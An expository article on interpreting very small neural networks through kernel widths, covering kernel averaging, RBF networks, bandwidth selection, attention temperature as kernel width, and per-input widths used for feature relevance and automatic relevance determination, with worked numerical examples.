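# Interpreting very small neural networks whose parameters have explicit meaning

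## What it means to read a network with a handful of parameters

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from small parts called units. Each unit takes in some numbers and computes one number from them. In the most common design, it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. Units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units.

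A parameter is any number in the network that training sets. Numbers that the designer fixes, such as the number of units, and numbers that the network stores as data are not parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make a loss small. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from known answers, often as an average squared difference. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, described this process as surface fitting. Training fits a surface to points that represent the known examples, and a prediction for a new input is a value read off the surface between those points.

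Many networks in use have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what such a network computes by reading its parameters, because the calculation is spread over many layers. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (Dawid, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) points out that direct inspection may work for a small enough network. Its limiting case is a network with one layer and no nonlinearity, which is ordinary linear regression. If the inputs share a common scale, a larger weight marks a more important input. Other small networks are nonlinear but are designed so that each parameter has a meaning fixed in advance. Most of them compare a new input with examples whose answers are already known.

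### Kernels, widths and feature weights

A kernel is a function that turns the distance between two inputs into a similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

K(x, xᵢ) = exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²) )

Here x is the new input, often called the query, xᵢ is a stored example, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The kernel width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It is also called the bandwidth, the smoothing parameter or the length-scale. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, at 2σ it is 0.14 and at 3σ about 0.01.

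When an input consists of several numbers, the squared distance is a sum with one term for each of them, and each term can carry its own multiplier:

K(x, xᵢ) = exp( −½ Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² ), with wⱼ = 1/σⱼ²

The multiplier wⱼ is a feature weight inside the distance. A wider kernel gives a smaller weight. For example, a width of 0.2 gives wⱼ = 25, and a width of 0.4 gives wⱼ = 6.25. If all the widths are equal, the formula reduces to the one above. Otherwise, inputs with narrower kernels count for more, which is why people read such widths as measures of relevance.

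Two other uses of "weight" cause confusion. The *Attention Pooling* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* multiplies the distance by w before squaring it, so w = 1/σ, and a width of 0.2 gives a weight of 5 instead of the 25 given by the convention above. "Feature weight" can also mean the number that multiplies an input in a weighted sum, as in linear regression. That number directly scales the input's contribution to the output and can be negative, whereas 1/σ² only changes which stored examples count as near.

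### Predicting by averaging stored answers

A kernel-averaging network predicts with a weighted average of the answers it has stored:

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the answer that belongs to example xᵢ. The formula is older than its life as a neural network. It goes back to Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*. Donald Specht recast it in 1991 as the general regression neural network, or GRNN, with one kernel for every training example.

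Zhong, Coggeshall and colleagues (2007) explain the reasoning behind it in *Gap-based estimation*. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer among all cases with the same input. Computing that average requires the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which is unknown. We can estimate this distribution by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training example and adding the bumps together. Substituting the estimate into the definition of the average and integrating over the possible answers gives the formula above.

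Four stored examples are enough to show how the network works. Each has two inputs from 0 to 1 and an answer of 0 or 1. The query is (0.6, 0.85), and both inputs have the same width, σ = 0.2, so 2σ² = 0.08.

| Stored example | Inputs | Answer | Squared distance to the query | Similarity | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.7225 | 0.0001 | under 0.1% |
| B | (0.3, 0.9) | 0 | 0.0925 | 0.3147 | 34.7% |
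| C | (0.7, 0.2) | 1 | 0.4325 | 0.0045 | 0.5% |
| D | (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.0425 | 0.5879 | 64.8% |

D differs from the query by 0.2 on the first input and 0.05 on the second, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0425, and D's similarity to the query is exp(−0.0425/0.08), or 0.588. The four similarities add up to 0.907. Those of C and D, whose answers are 1, add up to 0.592, so the prediction is 0.592/0.907, or about 0.65.

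Nearly all of that figure comes from B and D. B's answer is 0, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but it lowers the prediction by supplying about a third of the denominator. B has this much influence because it almost matches the query on the second input. In these four examples, however, the answer follows the first input (low for A and B, high for C and D) and is unrelated to the second. A single width cannot give the two inputs different importance.

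The network has one adjustable number, w. The calculation above set w to 0.2 by hand, and w becomes a parameter only when training picks its value. *Attention Pooling* trains w on 50 examples, predicting each from the other 49 and adjusting w in small steps that reduce the squared error.

Having only one parameter does not make the model small, however, because it cannot predict anything without the four examples, which amount to twelve stored numbers. In the words of the lecture slides *MATH829 kernel smoothing*, the model "is the entire training data set". *On Feature Selection Using Anisotropic General Regression Neural Network* (Amato, Guignard and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment in which the network had eight inputs, a width for each, and up to 10,000 training examples, so it had eight parameters but stored up to 90,000 numbers. A person can easily read the eight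 widths, but each prediction also depends on the training examples near the query.

### Radial basis function networks

The radial basis function network, or RBF network, can get by with fewer stored points. Broomhead and Lowe introduced it in the 1988 paper. Its hidden units respond to the distance between the input and a fixed point called a centre, and its output is a weighted sum of their responses:

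s(x) = λ₀ + Σₘ λₘ φ(‖x − cₘ‖)

The cₘ are the centres, φ is the function that turns distance into a response (often the Gaussian kernel), the λₘ are output weights, and λ₀ is a constant offset. In the strictest version, every training example is a centre, there is no offset, and the surface passes through every known answer. Lowe (2015) explains in *Radial Basis Function Networks*, a retrospective on the method, that this is a drawback with real data because the surface also reproduces the random errors in the measurements. Using fewer centres than examples gives a smoother surface.

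Once the centres and the width are fixed, only the output weights are unknown, and they enter the equation linearly. Finding them is therefore a least-squares problem with a guaranteed best solution. Broomhead and Lowe contrasted this with ordinary layered networks, which are trained step by step and may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

The four examples show how the two architectures differ. Suppose A, B, C and D serve as centres, the width is again 0.2, there is no offset, and the output must match all four answers exactly. This gives four equations in four unknowns, and the solution is λ = −0.038 for A, −0.039 for B and 0.992 for both C and D. The prediction for the query is then about 0.58, compared with 0.65 from averaging.

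Each output weight is the height of one of several overlapping bumps, so its value depends on its neighbours. The bump centred on D extends as far as B and would raise the output there to about 0.04, but the small negative weight on B cancels the excess. That weight is therefore not the output at B, which is 0, and its minus sign does not mean that B is evidence against anything.

The two networks give very different outputs far from all the examples. At the query (3, 3), every similarity is tiny. The kernel-averaging network divides by their sum, so D, the nearest example, determines almost all of the prediction, which is 1. The RBF network does not divide, so its output is practically 0.

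### Meaning by design and meaning found after training

The kernel width has a meaning before any data arrive, because the formula uses it as the scale for measuring distance. Broomhead and Lowe wanted something similar. They complained that in a multilayer perceptron, the standard layered network, the designer's choices are only implicitly linked to the resulting function, and they proposed a network with an explicit fitting procedure.

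A weight in an ordinary hidden unit has no such interpretation to begin with. After training, an analyst can notice that a unit responds to a certain pattern and propose that its weights detect that pattern. This is a hypothesis about one trained network, and someone has to test it. Having few weights shortens the inspection but doesn't give the weights a meaning, and some networks with only a few dozen weights remain puzzling.

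A single network can contain both kinds. Zhong and colleagues call the GRNN "simple but interpretable". D'Agostino, Ilievski and Shoemaker (2023) write in *Learning Active Subspaces and Discovering Important Features with Gaussian Radial Basis Functions* that people regard RBF networks as black boxes. Yet RBF networks contain the same kernel with the same width. The two judgements are compatible. The width keeps its designed meaning in both networks, but an RBF network may have hundreds of output weights. Knowing that each weight is the height of a bump does not tell a reader how the inputs produce the prediction.

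### Three senses of transparency

"Interpretable" is a loose word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divided it into transparency and explanation after the fact, which may be useful without showing how the model works. He then divided transparency into three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it arrives at a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this scheme to sort its candidate models.

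Lipton used simulatability to argue against calling whole families of models interpretable. A linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A person can simulate the kernel-averaging network on paper in a few minutes if it has four examples. With 10,000 examples, the equation and the explanation of the width stay the same, so the network is just as decomposable, but it has too many exponentials to work out by hand.

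The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Very small networks are a reason to doubt this. A person can calculate the output of a network with ten ordinary weights without knowing what any particular weight does. A network can also lose algorithmic transparency while staying the same size and no harder to simulate. With the centres and width held fixed, an RBF network has a guaranteed best set of output weights. If training also chooses the width, the problem becomes nonconvex, as D'Agostino and colleagues note, so the search may end in different places from different starting points.

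### What to ask of a parameter

Interpreting a parameter means finding out what it does in the computation, what people take it to reveal about the data or the world, and whether the data determine its value.

Knowing what each parameter was designed to mean explains only what the network computes. Conclusions about the world need further support, even in the simplest models. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk with vaccination among its inputs. Textbooks explain the weight on vaccination as the strength of an association, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The arithmetic is equally clear in both versions, but a reader who took the sign to show whether the vaccine helps or harms would draw opposite conclusions from them.

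A parameter is identifiable if the function or the data determine its value uniquely. Dawid and colleagues warn that learning problems often have no unique solution, in which case the same data and training procedure can produce different weights and so different "interpretations". The width of the RBF network has a clear meaning, but the four examples do not identify it. For a Gaussian kernel and distinct examples, the equations for the output weights have a solution at every width. Widths of 0.2 and 0.1 therefore both reproduce the four known answers exactly, but the prediction for the query is about 0.58 at a width of 0.2 and about 0.12 at a width of 0.1.

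## The kernel width: how near an example must be to count

A kernel-averaging network divides each example's similarity to the query by the sum of all the similarities, so an example's influence depends on how its distance compares with the other distances. If two examples lie at squared distances d₁² and d₂² from the query, the ratio of their shares is

exp( −(d₁² − d₂²) / (2σ²) )

In the four-example network, B's squared distance from the query is 0.05 larger than D's. At σ = 0.2, B has 0.54 times as much influence as D. At σ = 0.05 the ratio is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the network predicts 1.00, the answer stored for D, the nearest example. At σ = 10 all four examples have almost equal influence. The prediction is then 0.50, the mean of the stored answers, and it would be almost the same for any other query in the unit square.

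### Learning the width

Training only to reduce the error on the stored examples drives the kernel width σ to zero, so this error can't be used to choose the width. Each example is at distance zero from itself, so its similarity to itself is 1 at every width. As the kernel narrows, the other examples lose their influence, until the network reproduces every known answer exactly.

The usual remedy is leave-one-out error. To predict example i, the network drops it from both sums and uses only the others:

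LOO(σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( ŷ₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ )²

Here ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction made without example i. For the four examples, the two errors behave as follows:

| Width σ | Prediction for the query | Error on stored examples | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The leave-one-out error keeps falling as the kernel widens, so no finite width is best. A's nearest neighbour is C and B's is D, because each pair nearly matches on the second input, but the answers within each pair are opposite. With one width for both inputs, the network does best by ignoring distance altogether. Even then, its error is higher than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would give. A separate width for each input would let the network ignore only the second input.

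With more data there is usually a best width in between, and gradient descent can look for it. This requires the slope of each prediction with respect to σ:

∂ŷ/∂σ = (1/σ³) Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ² (yᵢ − ŷ)

where pᵢ is the share of example i and dᵢ its distance from the query. Widening the kernel moves influence towards distant examples, and the prediction moves towards their answers. At σ = 0.2 the slope for our query is −1.34, mostly because B is farther away than D and has the lower answer. Widening the kernel to 0.21 lowers the prediction from 0.653 to 0.641. Training computes such a slope for every left-out example, multiplies it by twice that example's error, averages the products and moves σ a small step in the direction that reduces the total error.

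*An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator* (2017) proves that, for a Gaussian kernel, the cross-validation error is differentiable in the bandwidth and has a minimum within the set of bandwidths considered. Cross-validation tests a model on held-out examples, and leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one at a time. Amato and colleagues fitted their widths with limited-memory BFGS, which uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose better steps.

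Another way to stop the width from collapsing is to penalise narrow kernels. D'Agostino and colleagues did this for RBF networks after finding that training without a penalty could produce very sharply peaked functions. With a single width, their penalty is proportional to 1/σ², so it grows quickly as the kernel narrows. They also penalised large output weights, but in their experiments the kernel penalty seemed to matter more. The designer sets the strength of the penalty, so a width fitted this way partly reflects that choice.

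### Does the width measure the scale of the phenomenon?

The kernel width that predicts best tends to be narrower when the answer varies quickly with the input, but it also depends on how much data there is and how noisy the data are. A fitted width is therefore only a rough guide to the distance over which the phenomenon changes, though people often read it as that distance.

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between bias and variance. A wide kernel causes bias, a systematic error, because it averages over examples whose true answers differ from the one at the query. A narrow kernel causes high variance, meaning the prediction would change a lot with a fresh sample, because it averages too few answers for their random errors to cancel.

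For one input, Barreiro-Ures, Cao and Francisco-Fernández (2021), in *Bagging cross-validated bandwidth selection in nonparametric regression estimation*, give the sum of the squared bias and the variance, averaged over the data, as approximately

B σ⁴ + V / (nσ)

V is proportional to the variance of the noise, added up over the range of the input. B depends on the curvature of the true function, and also on its slope wherever the density of the data changes. The density matters because a query with more examples on one side than on the other gets an average that leans towards the crowded side. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best width:

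σ* = (V / 4B)^(1/5) · n^(−1/5)

If the amount of data grows a hundredfold and everything else stays the same, the best width shrinks to 100^(−1/5), or about 40%, of its former value. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples V and widens the best kernel by about 32%, the same effect as losing three quarters of the data. A wide kernel can therefore result from a smooth function, noisy measurements or a small sample.

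With d inputs and a common width, the number of examples within a radius σ is proportional to nσᵈ, so the lecture notes *Multivariate Nadaraya-Watson estimator* give a variance of order 1/(nσᵈ). Balancing this against the same σ⁴ gives a best width proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)). With eight inputs, 100 times as much data reduces the best width only to about 68% of its previous value.

This rate requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the function and the data density be smooth, and that B not be zero. B is zero for a constant function, for example, and the best width is then infinite. If we assume only that the function has a bounded slope, the best width for one input shrinks as n^(−1/3), according to *Mean squared error of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator*. A hundredfold increase in data then reduces the width to about 22% of its original value.

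The rate also doesn't account for the edges of the data, where all of a query's neighbours lie on one side. *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the function is steep enough at the edges, the total squared error of kernel averaging falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)). The matching width is proportional to n^(−1/(d+3)), so with one input, it shrinks to about 32% of its earlier value when there are a hundred times as many examples. Fitting a local straight line removes this edge effect and improves the error rate to n^(−4/(d+4)).

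Leave-one-out fitting adds its own uncertainty. Barreiro-Ures and colleagues show that the fitted width typically differs from the best one by an amount proportional to n^(−3/10). Since the best width shrinks as n^(−1/5), the relative error falls only as n^(−1/10), so with a hundred times more data it is still 63% of its original size. To reduce this error, they fit widths on many random subsamples of size r, multiply each by (r/n)^(1/5) and average the results. For example, a width fitted on 1,000 examples is multiplied by about 0.4 for use on 100,000.

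Geographically weighted regression fits a separate linear regression at each place and gives nearby data more weight. Geographers often interpret its kernel width as the spatial scale of a process. *On the notion of ‘bandwidth’ in geographically weighted regression models* (Fotheringham, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested this interpretation and contrasted it with the view common in statistics, that the width is a tuning parameter with no true value beyond the one that optimises a score.

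The researchers simulated data at 400 places on a grid. At each place, the outcome was a local slope multiplied by an input, plus noise. They generated the slopes in three ways, controlling how much they varied and how similar neighbouring slopes were, and then fitted the kernel width. The fitted width shrank when the slopes varied more and when neighbouring slopes were more alike, and it grew with more noise. Variation in the slopes had the strongest effect, so the researchers accept the width as an indicator of spatial scale. But a wide kernel could also come from a weak relationship, or from slopes that varied with little spatial pattern. Every simulation had 400 places, so the experiment did not test the effect of sample size.

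Fitted widths are safest to compare when the sample sizes, noise and input distributions are similar. A fitted width of 0.2 does not by itself mean that the phenomenon changes over a distance of 0.2.

### The length-scale of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process uses the same kernel formula for a different purpose. It is a probability distribution over functions, and the kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The width, usually called the length-scale ℓ in this setting, is a parameter of the assumed function. A long length-scale means the function changes slowly. The noise in the answers has a separate parameter.

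If a function comes from such a distribution, its length-scale is the same whether we observe it at a hundred points or ten thousand. The prediction can still become more detailed with more data, because a Gaussian process solves for the weights of all the stored examples together, and some weights may be negative, whereas kernel averaging takes a simple average. With the noise set to zero, the process's mean prediction is exactly that of the RBF network with every example as a centre, which gave 0.58 for our query at a width of 0.2. The length-scale ℓ describes only how similar nearby answers are, while σ in kernel averaging also determines how many of them to average.

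Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, explains the usual way to fit it. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed answers after averaging over all the functions that the process allows. Its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ K_y⁻¹ y − ½ log |K_y| − (n/2) log 2π

where y is the list of answers and K_y is the matrix of kernel values between the examples, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises flexibility: a process that could produce almost any set of answers must give each particular set a low probability. Cai points out that the averaging is essential. Choosing the function and the length-scale together to maximise the likelihood would drive the length-scale to zero and fit the noise, just as the error on stored examples does in kernel averaging.

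A fitted length-scale is an estimate that depends on the assumed model, and the data may not determine it. Preliminary simulations by Fotheringham and colleagues suggest that the width in a spatial Gaussian process model responds to variation, spatial pattern and noise much as the width in geographically weighted regression does.

### The same width inside an attention layer

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, contain a calculation very close to kernel averaging. A transformer divides text into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of the available tokens and averages their values:

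output = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)

The dot product q·kᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest scores. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum is called softmax. Each key corresponds to a stored example's input, and each value to that example's answer.

To obtain the Gaussian kernel, expand the squared distance:

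‖q − kᵢ‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖kᵢ‖² − 2 q·kᵢ

Dividing by −2σ² and taking the exponential splits the kernel into three factors:

exp(−‖q − kᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) = exp(q·kᵢ/σ²) · exp(−‖q‖²/(2σ²)) · exp(−‖kᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

The factor containing ‖q‖ is the same for every example and cancels in the average. If all the keys have the same norm, the last factor cancels too. This leaves softmax attention with τ = σ², so the kernel width is the square root of the temperature.

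Ordinary transformers divide the dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) and *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (2026) both give the resulting kernel width as d^(1/4), which is 2.83 for d = 64. If the query and keys all have norm 1, no key can be more than 2 from the query, so every key is within one width of it. The best possible match then gets only e^(2/8), or 1.28, times the weight of the worst. Sharp attention with this scaling therefore requires vectors with larger norms.

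*Cubit* (2026) describes a version in which a learned number w multiplies the scores. The kernel width is then 1/√w when the keys have equal norms. A very large w concentrates the weight on the most similar tokens, the same nearest-neighbour limit as σ = 0.05 in the four-example network.

The equivalence fails when the keys have different norms, because softmax attention then multiplies each Gaussian similarity by an extra factor, exp(‖kᵢ‖²/(2σ²)), which favours long keys wherever the query is. Using the four examples' inputs directly as keys, with τ = 0.04 to match σ = 0.2, changes the prediction from 0.65 to 0.995, because D has the longest key and the extra factor almost eliminates B's influence. Zuo and colleagues view unequal norms more favourably, because the extra factor can carry information about position and the scale of the vectors can adjust the effective width to the data.

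Learned projections also change what the width measures. The layer computes its queries and keys by multiplying token vectors by learned matrices, so the distance is between transformed vectors. If the query and key matrices differ, a token may not be its own closest match. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts attention, which uses the answers to learn its measure of similarity, with standard kernel averaging, which uses only geometric distance. A kernel-averaging network with fitted widths lies between the two, since it uses the answers to set the scale of the distance but doesn't otherwise transform the inputs.

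A transformer layer also has many attention units, called heads, each with its own projections, and later layers work on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. A single width therefore can't describe the whole network, though it may describe the averaging in one head.

### What training does to the width of attention

*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention head trained on many small regression problems, a case simple enough for the width to keep its meaning. Each problem consists of n inputs with noisy answers, followed by a query. The trained head handles a new problem by using the examples in it, without further training, which is what "in-context learning" means.

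The paper fixes most of the weights, leaving one matrix M that determines the score between two inputs. It proves that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the best M multiplies every direction by the same number w. By the derivation above, w = 1/σ², so training the head amounts to choosing a kernel width.

Their main theorem relates w to the number of examples n, the greatest slope L in the family of functions and the noise variance s². For functions made of two linear pieces joined at a crease, and within a stated range of noise, the best w lies between

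(nL²/s²)^(1/(d+2)) and (nL²/s²)^(2/(d+2))

up to constants that depend on the number of inputs d. Steeper functions and more examples call for a narrower kernel, and more noise for a wider one, as in the classical theory. The bounds are loose, however. With d = 5, and taking the exponents at face value, a hundred times more examples would reduce the width to somewhere between 52% and 72%.

The experiments used five inputs and, by default, 20 examples per problem, a maximum slope of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The researchers varied one setting at a time over ten trials. The size of M increased with the slope of the functions, for both creased functions and cosines. During training, it grew more slowly with more noise and faster with more examples. These results agree with the theorem, but the noise and sample-size comparisons are less direct evidence about the final best width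 because they track growth during training.

A second experiment tested whether the head had learned anything about the functions beyond their steepness. With 200 examples per problem, heads trained on straight-line, creased or cosine functions with the same maximum slope did about equally well on all three kinds. Heads trained on cosines ten times flatter or ten times steeper than the test cosines did much worse. The "scale of the phenomenon" reading fits these results well because the noise and the number of examples were fixed. The paper also proves that removing the softmax leaves a large error on the creased functions. Without the softmax, multiplying M by a constant changes all the weights in proportion, so there is no width to adjust.

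The width used in training may not suit the task when test problems differ from training problems. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a formula for the best temperature in this case. Under its assumptions, keeping the training temperature reduces accuracy whenever the formula gives a different value. Where attention is equivalent to kernel averaging, changing the temperature refits the width without retraining anything else.

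A longer text supplies more keys, so the number of stored examples also changes in use. Santos and colleagues note that several recent designs make the width depend on the length of the text. The Memory Mosaics architecture keeps the link to kernel averaging explicit by giving all keys the same norm and using the same vector as query and key. *Memory Mosaics at scale* (2025) describes a version that has an adaptive width, is about the size of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and was trained on a trillion tokens.

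Santos and colleagues also changed the shape of the kernel. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so in a long text many weak matches can together dilute a few good ones. They showed that sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero, is equivalent to averaging with a kernel that is zero beyond a finite distance. The temperature is still a single number, but the kernel's width also depends on how the keys score, so it changes from query to query. In Memory Mosaics, these kernels performed competitively on language modelling and in-context learning.

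## One width per input, read as a measure of relevance

A kernel-averaging network with a separate width for each input can ignore one input and still use the others. This works because the Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per input:

K(x, xᵢ) = Πⱼ exp( −(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) )

As the width σⱼ grows, factor j approaches 1 for every stored example, so input j stops affecting which examples count as near. When σⱼ is very small, an example that differs from the query on input j loses almost all its influence.

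In the four-example network, suppose the first width stays at 0.2 and the second rises from 0.2 to 10:

| Stored example | Answer | Factor from input 1 | Factor from input 2 at σ₂ = 0.2 | Factor from input 2 at σ₂ = 10 | Share at σ₂ = 0.2 | Share at σ₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.997 | under 0.1% | 6.9% |
| B | 0 | 0.325 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 34.7% | 16.7% |
| C | 1 | 0.882 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.5% | 45.2% |
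| D | 1 | 0.607 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 64.8% | 31.2% |

C is close to the query on the first input and far from it on the second, so it gains the most weight when the second input is ignored. The prediction rises from about 0.65 to 0.76. The leave-one-out error falls from 0.81 to 0.016, because each example's nearest neighbour on the first input has the same answer.

Training can find such a width by following the slope of the predictions. The slope's formula is the same as for a single width, except that the squared difference on input j replaces the squared distance. The formula's factor of 1/σⱼ³ makes the slope fade quickly as the kernel widens, so training usually stops at some large finite width. For inputs between 0 and 1, widths of 10 and 100 give practically the same predictions, so an input with a width of 100 isn't necessarily less relevant than one with a width of 10.

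### A cutoff at a width of one

Amato and colleagues used these widths to select inputs. Their model, an anisotropic GRNN, has a separate width for each input, a design they credit to Specht. Their algorithm rescales every input to the range 0 to 1, trains the widths and keeps each input whose width is 1 or less.

The researchers first tested the method on the Butterfly data, an artificial problem with eight inputs. Two of these, X₁ and X₂, vary uniformly between −5 and 5, and a fixed neural network with ten hidden units computes the answer from them. Three redundant inputs are functions of the first two: log₁₀(X₁ + 5), X₁² − X₂² and X₁⁴ − X₂⁴. The last three are irrelevant: a random number, a logarithm computed from it, and the sum of the two. The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of three sizes (2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples). On average, X₁ and X₂ had the smallest widths at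 every dataset size.

A second test used 2,000 examples and shuffled one input at a time, which keeps the input's values but destroys its connection with the answer. Shuffling a relevant input raised its width above 1 and tended to lower the widths of two of the redundant inputs. Shuffling the irrelevant random number changed almost nothing. These results are good evidence that the widths respond to the information an input carries, at least when examples are plentiful and two inputs fully determine the answer.

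The cutoff has a weaker justification, because an input with a width of 1 can still affect the prediction. Amato and colleagues argue that above this width, the kernel gives all the training points nearly the same small value, making the input's contribution negligible. But the factor for an input between 0 and 1 ranges from 0.61 to 1 at σ = 1. Suppose two stored examples match the query equally well on every other input. One also matches on this input and has the answer 1, while the other lies at the opposite end of the range and has the answer 0. The prediction is then 0.62 at a width of 1, 0.53 at a width of 2 and 0.50 without the input. Together, six rejected inputs with widths just above 1 can reduce an example's similarity to about e⁻³, or 0.05.

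An irrelevant input can also pass the cutoff. In the four-example network, widths of 0.01 and 0.05 give a leave-one-out error of practically zero, because the first input still determines the nearest neighbour. Both widths are far below 1, even though the second input has nothing to do with the answer. The rescaling also affects the widths, because one extreme value can squeeze an input's other values into a tenth of the interval, which makes the width that suits them ten times narrower.

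The researchers compared this method with other selection methods on three real datasets and an artificial one (Friedman), in which 5 of the 30 inputs are relevant. Two of these other methods, the F-test and mutual information, score each input separately by its association with the answer. Correlation-based feature selection (CFS) searches for inputs that correlate with the answer but not with each other. ReliefF scores an input by checking whether differences in it between neighbouring examples go with differences in the answer. The researchers gave each selected set to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and measured its error on held-out data over 20 runs. The table shows the mean squared error, with the number of inputs kept in brackets.

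| Dataset | Anisotropic GRNN | ReliefF | CFS | Mutual information | F-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 0.004 (6) | 0.002 (10) | 0.03 (6) | 0.03 (10) | 0.02 (10) |
| Breast Cancer | 0.076 (11) | 0.077 (11) | 0.077 (10) | 0.077 (11) | 0.081 (11) |
| California Housing | 0.012 (7) | 0.011 (6) | 0.013 (6) | 0.015 (6) | 0.016 (6) |
| Diabetes | 0.033 (8) | 0.032 (5) | 0.032 (8) | 0.042 (5) | 0.044 (5) |

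ReliefF had a lower error than the GRNN on three of the four datasets, although Amato and colleagues conclude that their method did as well as the others or better in every case. On California Housing and Diabetes, the gap is no larger than the variation between runs, so those results are best read as ties, as is the GRNN's small advantage on Breast Cancer. On the Friedman data, ReliefF's error was half the GRNN's, a difference several times the variation between runs. The GRNN kept fewer inputs there, but it may have missed one of the five relevant ones, since the few extra inputs ReliefF kept would not normally halve a random forest's error if they were all irrelevant. The benchmark supports the widths as a reasonable way to choose a set of inputs, but it doesn't test whether the order of the widths reflects the inputs' importance.

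### Relevance in Bayesian neural networks

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives each input its own width or penalty, learns this value from the data, and treats a large value as a sign that the input is irrelevant. It began in ordinary neural networks, where the value was a penalty, as a way to keep irrelevant inputs from making predictions worse. MacKay explains in *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* that even irrelevant inputs correlate with the answer by chance in a finite dataset, so a network trained in the usual way gives them nonzero weights.

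A Bayesian network starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the weights before any data arrive. MacKay's prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, and its inverse variance α acts as a penalty: the larger α is, the more strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. All the weights that lead from one input to the hidden units share one α, and each input has its own. After finding the best weights, the method updates each penalty:

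1/α = Σ w² / γ

The sum runs over the weights from that input, and γ is the number of those weights that the data determine well. If the weights are small, the update increases the penalty, which shrinks them further. An irrelevant input therefore tends to get a large penalty and have almost no influence.

MacKay used this method to win a 1993 competition run by an American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, which had about 150 entrants according to Cai. In one part, entrants had to predict a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water from weather measurements and the time. MacKay trained networks with four to eight hidden units and 28 penalties each, then inspected the penalties. For heating water, the time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant inputs. The current humidity was not relevant, but its average over 72 hours was.

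To see how much ARD had helped, MacKay continued training the final networks with only three penalties. Their error on held-out data rose by between 5% and 30%. On the competition's test data, the typical error with ARD was lower for electricity (64.7 against 71.2 without it) and cooling water (0.642 against 0.668) but higher for heating water (0.532 against 0.495). MacKay suggests that ARD may have helped most in choosing which inputs to include, especially averages over long periods.

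The competition also showed that a learned relationship can fail when conditions change. The building turned out to be a university engineering centre in Texas. The staff holiday ended on 1 January, but the students stayed away for another couple of weeks, and MacKay thinks this may explain a large bias in the electricity predictions. The training data ended on 31 December, so they could not have taught a network how the building behaved in that period. An input's relevance to the fitted function is therefore its relevance under the conditions that produced the training data.

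### From networks to Gaussian processes

MacKay looked for the most probable set of penalties and warned that, when there are many penalties, this set can represent the whole distribution poorly. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal used a sampling method that averages over many plausible settings, and found that the Bayesian approach determined the relevance of inputs effectively. Neal also proved that, with suitable priors, a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units approaches infinity. This result connected the penalties in a network with the widths in a kernel.

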